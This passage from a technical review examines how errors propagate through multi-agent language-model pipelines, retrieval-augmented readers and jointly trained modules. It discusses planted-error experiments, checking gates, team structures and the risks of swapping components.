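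After the researcher finished, a program altered 346 numbers, two or three for each of 140 questions. It changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. Singh and Pawar describe four states that such an error passes through: raw fact, derived figure, narrative and invisible. In their example, a false cost of $71.2 billion leads the analyst to calculate an 8.3% increase. The writer attributes the increase to supply-chain problems, and the reviewer approves the explanation.

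The study tested two ways of finding the errors after each stage. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without seeing any sources, and a program compared the numbers with the correct ones.

| Output of | GPT-4o | Number-matching program | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

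Both methods found fewer errors after the analyst and writer had reworked the numbers, but the reviewer had little effect on detection. Neither method found the remaining 23.7% of errors in the final report, though some of these may no longer have been there. In a separate experiment with a pipeline built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 60.7% of the planted errors reached the final report without any checks in place. Most of the others disappeared when the writer condensed the analysis.

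That experiment also tested a *gate* at each handoff, a program that compared the numbers with reference values and told the next agent to correct any wrong ones. Singh and Pawar define the escape rate as the share of errors that a gate missed. The last column below is a rough recalculation of this rate that counts only errors still in the text, assuming each error a gate flagged was still there.

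| Handoff | Reported escape rate | Planted errors still in the text | Escape rate among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher to analyst | 24.6% | 96.8% | 22% |
| Analyst to writer | 48.3% | 70.2% | 26% |
| Writer to reviewer | 89.3% | 24.6% | 57% |

The reported rates understate how well the late gates performed, because they count errors that earlier gates had already removed as misses by later gates. Detection still became harder after the writer, but not by as much as reported.

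Singh and Pawar then multiply the three reported rates to predict how many errors survive all the gates:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%

The measured figure was 16.2%. The paper attributes the difference to gates that missed reformatted or rounded numbers, but the formula has a larger problem. It assumes a *first-order Markov process*, in which an error's chance of escaping depends only on its current state, not on how it got there. The first gate missed 85 errors and the other two caught only five of them, so about 94% of the errors that passed the first gate also passed the others, while the formula predicts 43%. An error in a format that the first gate cannot match will often get past the next gate for the same reason.

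The prediction came fairly close to the measured figure only because many errors vanished without any gate catching them. The model can't represent these cases because its four states don't include "left out" or "corrected". *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) uses a more flexible model, in which an error score can rise, fall or recover from one agent to the next. Each agent in that paper also receives the original prompt and all earlier outputs, which gives it more chances to notice a mistake.

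Early checking worked much better than a single check at the end, which left 58.4% of errors in the report. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of timing, because no agent came after the final check to make corrections. Correcting an error was also harder than catching it. In 87 of the 266 cases that the gates caught, the next agent removed the wrong figure without inserting the right one.

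### Measuring how each agent responds to an error

An alternative to multiplying accuracies is to measure how strongly each agent reacts to a change in its input. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, ran systems with and without a planted error and used a language model to score how much each agent's input and output changed. From these scores they estimated two tables of numbers for each agent. One, A, shows how changes in other agents' messages alter its input, and the other, M, shows how a changed input alters its output. For three agents in a row, the predicted change in the final output is

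M₃A₃M₂A₂M₁z

where z is the change in the first agent's input. If an agent ignores the error, its M is close to zero and little reaches the next agent. If it builds further false claims on the error, M is large.

For three Qwen models, these predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.85 with the measured changes, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for a method that predicted the last change directly from the first. They were better at ranking conditions by how much an error affected the output than at estimating the size of the effect. The measured changes in output are also not necessarily errors.

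The same measurements help separate an agent's own mistakes from inherited ones. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent in a workflow and tried to identify it. They were right 43% of the time when they picked the agent whose work had deteriorated most, and 77% of the time when they first subtracted the deterioration that earlier agents could explain.

### A tool-using agent and a constrained pipeline

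When a system with more steps performs worse, compounding errors may not be the cause. In *Less Is More*, Narasimhan (2026) compared three ways of answering questions about source code with Joern, a code-analysis program that has its own query language. In the first, the language model wrote the query directly. In the second, the model filled in a form with fixed fields, and an ordinary program turned the form into a query. In the third, an agent could choose among five tools for up to ten steps and then write an answer.

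With Qwen 2.5 72B, the constrained pipeline produced the correct results in 58.3% of trials, compared with 43.3% for direct generation and 25.0% for the agent. The agent used about eight times as many tokens as the pipeline and never solved a task that the pipeline could not.

Narasimhan suggests that errors compounded over the agent's steps, but calls this explanation "structural rather than experimentally isolated". The agent averaged 4.8 steps. If each step were 90% accurate, the usual multiplication would predict about 60% success, more than twice the measured 25.0%. Multiplication alone would explain the measured score if each step were about 75% accurate, but the study did not measure accuracy per step.

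Some of the agent's failures fit the explanation better than others. Sometimes it retrieved a large, partly relevant set of results and then reasoned incorrectly from it, so one step harmed the next. It also explored unproductively, and 8 of its 60 runs reached the step limit without an answer. In other runs it got the right result from a tool but reported it incorrectly, which could happen after a single step. The agent's score also depended on how answers were compared, because it returned text while the other methods returned query results. A looser comparison raised its score to 35.0%.

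The pipeline also had an advantage unrelated to the number of steps, because its hand-written translator covered every task in the benchmark and the model never had to write a query. Starting the agent partway through correct runs would test compounding more directly. The exact size of the gap is also uncertain, since the benchmark has only 20 tasks, each repeated three times.

### Error amplification in different team structures

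In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks, including financial analysis, web browsing and software engineering. Each system had the same tools and the same total budget of reasoning tokens, so each agent in a team had fewer tokens than an agent working alone.

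Their measure of *trace-level error amplification* uses the tokens in each run to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. The last column of the table instead divides a team's failure rate by the single agent's, both calculated from average success rates.

| Structure | Who reads the agents' work | Success | Trace-level amplification | Relative failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
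| Single agent | The agent itself | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | Nobody; a program joins the outputs | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | All the other agents | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralized | A coordinator | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | A coordinator and some other agents | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

Independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent, so the figure of 17.2 does not mean that they made 17 times as many mistakes. Kim and colleagues put the relative failure rate of teams at about 1.1 to 1.3, slightly above what these averages imply. The independent teams' high score reflects the lack of any check before the outputs are joined. It cannot come from one agent building on another's mistake, because independent agents never read one another's work.

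Amplification did not significantly predict success once Kim and colleagues accounted for other factors, such as efficiency. The type of task mattered far more. In financial analysis, where agents could study different documents in parallel, centralized teams succeeded 63.1% of the time and single agents 34.9%. In a planning game based on Minecraft, single agents succeeded 56.8% of the time and teams 17.0% to 34.6%. Some teams assigned one agent to look up a recipe and another to check the inventory, although a single agent could do the whole task in three steps.

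Studies that deliberately introduce faults disagree about which structure is safest:

- *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) made individual agents produce errors. Accuracy fell by 5.51 points in hierarchical teams, 10.54 in flat ones and 23.72 in linear chains.
- With faulty messages, Zhou and colleagues measured 53.0% success for flat teams, 3.3% for sequential ones and 3.2% for hierarchical ones.
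- *From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that errors quickly reached every agent in teams with a central hub and spread more slowly in decentralized ones.

The type of fault explains much of the disagreement. A coordinator can reject a bad answer from one worker, but if the coordinator is wrong or its messages are lost, every agent below it is affected. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, nearly all of the flat team's advantage came at the point where agents passed evidence to a final checker, where the flat team had another route to the same evidence. Switching to the flat structure rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of failed runs, while switching to a different language model rescued 0.2% to 4.5%.

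A second route helps only if it leads to independent information, because agents cannot correct a mistake through more discussion if none of them has seen the correct information. Averaged over six team structures, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points when Yu and colleagues gave false information to one agent, and by 16 to 27 points when they gave it to all the agents that read the shared input. In one team where agents exchanged messages freely, accuracy dropped from 38% to 8%.

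Feedback to earlier stages can also keep errors from spreading. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which systems with feedback loops neutralized more than 40% of the faults that caused a linear pipeline to collapse. The experiment covered only three systems and used only artificial faults.

### Readers trained on retrieved passages

The systems above mostly rely on prompts, but developers can also train a stage on the kind of output it will receive from earlier stages. The best-studied case is *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a retriever finds passages and a language model, the *reader*, uses them to answer a question. Annotators can mark the passages that contain the answer, called gold passages. In use, however, the reader also receives irrelevant or misleading passages, and the gold passage may be missing.

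Training a reader model on retrieved passages doesn't require labeling the passages. The developer runs the retriever on the training questions and keeps the known answers as targets. Out-of-fold predictions are needed only if the retriever was trained on those questions. The answer stays correct whatever the retriever finds, just as a reference translation stays correct when the transcript contains errors. But when no passage supports the answer, this target trains the reader model to guess, as in the earlier example of a missing database column.

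*Assessing "Implicit" Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning a reader only on gold passages can make it less able to ignore distracting ones. Fine-tuning on a mix of both greatly improved its answers when the passages were distracting and did not lower its accuracy on gold passages, even when only half the training examples contained gold passages. The retriever was not learning, so the gain came from preparing the reader for its inputs. This avoided the trade-off seen when a translator trained only on machine transcripts.

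The mixture has to include the kinds of failure that occur in use. *DACL-RAG* (2025) reports that an earlier training method scored below the baseline, and attributes this to the method always including a gold passage among the distracting ones. A reader trained this way learns only from cases where the answer is present. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) describes a training set that avoids this. Half of its hardest examples contain one relevant passage and four highly distracting ones, and the other half contain five distracting ones.

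False passages need different treatment from irrelevant ones. *Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025) trains a stage that condenses passages before the reader model sees them, and finds that factual errors in the passages matter more than irrelevant text. Its training data therefore include passages altered to contain errors. If a question has N passages with evidence for the answer, at most one is altered. Each passage has a 1/(N + 1) chance of being altered, and there is the same chance that none is. With three such passages, a quarter of the examples have no altered passage, and the rest have one false passage and two true ones. The model can then learn to compare sources, but only because most of the evidence still supports the right answer.

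*Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation* (2025) found that replacing the least relevant passages in training with random ones did not necessarily make reader models more robust in new subject areas. Random passages are usually easier to dismiss than a retriever's mistakes, which tend to resemble the question.

### Training several modules together

Joint training changes the upstream stages as well as the reader. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained three modules around a fixed retriever:

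1. A rewriter splits the question into simpler ones.
2. The retriever finds passages for each.
3. A selector chooses the useful ones from ten candidates.
4. A generator writes the answer.

One language model with 8 billion parameters filled all three trainable roles. It first learned the basic tasks from supervised examples for each role. Reinforcement learning then gave every module the same reward, the F1 score of the final answer, minus penalties for faults such as asking more than four sub-questions or selecting the same passage twice. This phase required no labels for the best sub-questions or passages. The table gives F1 on three question-answering datasets.

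| Dataset | After supervised training | After joint training |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 44.7 | 48.3 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 43.0 | 46.4 |
| AmbigQA | 46.7 | 48.6 |

Training without intermediate labels gives a less precise signal. If the generator misreads a good passage, the selector's reward falls too. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem* (2026) also lacks labels for individual documents, so it trains a passage ranker and a generator on a shared reward. It estimates how much each document contributes to success, and describes the estimate as coarse and noisy.

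The gain from joint training could come from better sub-questions and passages, from a generator that handles flawed ones better, or from a generator that writes better answers in general. When Chen and colleagues left each module out of the joint training in turn, leaving out the selector reduced performance the least, which they attribute to the generator learning to ignore irrelevant passages.

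Their other results give this explanation little support. A system without a selector scored 45.0 on HotpotQA before joint training and 47.9 after, compared with 44.7 and 48.3 for the full system. The selector therefore made little difference even before the generator had joint training. Researchers could separate the causes by running the old generator on the new passages to measure the upstream improvement, and the new generator on the old passages to measure the downstream one.

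Sharing one model across roles saves computation but may limit specialization. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) trained a searcher and a generator together, either with one shared set of added weights or with a separate set for each role. The version with shared weights learned slightly faster at first, but the version with separate weights overtook it. The book summarizer did better with one model for all levels, probably because its tasks were much more alike.

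### Replacing an upstream stage

Developers often replace one part of such a system when a better model appears. Moving to a better retriever seems fairly safe for a reader trained on a mixture of passages, since these readers did as well on gold passages, which a perfect retriever would supply, as readers trained on gold passages alone. Moving to a worse retriever is riskier for a reader trained only on gold passages. In either case, a retriever that makes unfamiliar kinds of mistakes could cause trouble, as a new tagger did for parsers.

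Jointly trained agents may depend on one another more closely than separately trained ones. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) trained a planning agent and a tool-using agent to find paths. The pair reached 16% accuracy when each agent was trained alone and 96% when they were trained together. Swapping the jointly trained agents' roles lowered accuracy to 6%. This drop shows that the agents had specialized, but swapping roles is a much harsher change than replacing the planner with a newer one.

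*Compositional RL* (2026) tests a case closer to an ordinary upgrade. Training one model alone with reinforcement learning raised its score on a multilingual knowledge test by 6.2 points, but when that model worked with others, the system's score fell by 3.6 points. Training on the group's result instead improved the system over the untrained model in all 24 comparisons. A new component's higher score is therefore not enough to justify swapping it in without testing the whole system.

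Retraining the later stages after a replacement does not always help, as Wu and colleagues found with the car detector in *Fixes That Fail*. They explain that, in general, a better upstream model can make the remaining problem more complicated, for example by requiring a curved boundary between categories where a straight one had been nearly sufficient. A downstream model that can draw only straight boundaries will then do worse, however much data it has. A model that is flexible enough may still need more examples than before to find the new boundary, and collecting more data would solve the problem only in this second case.
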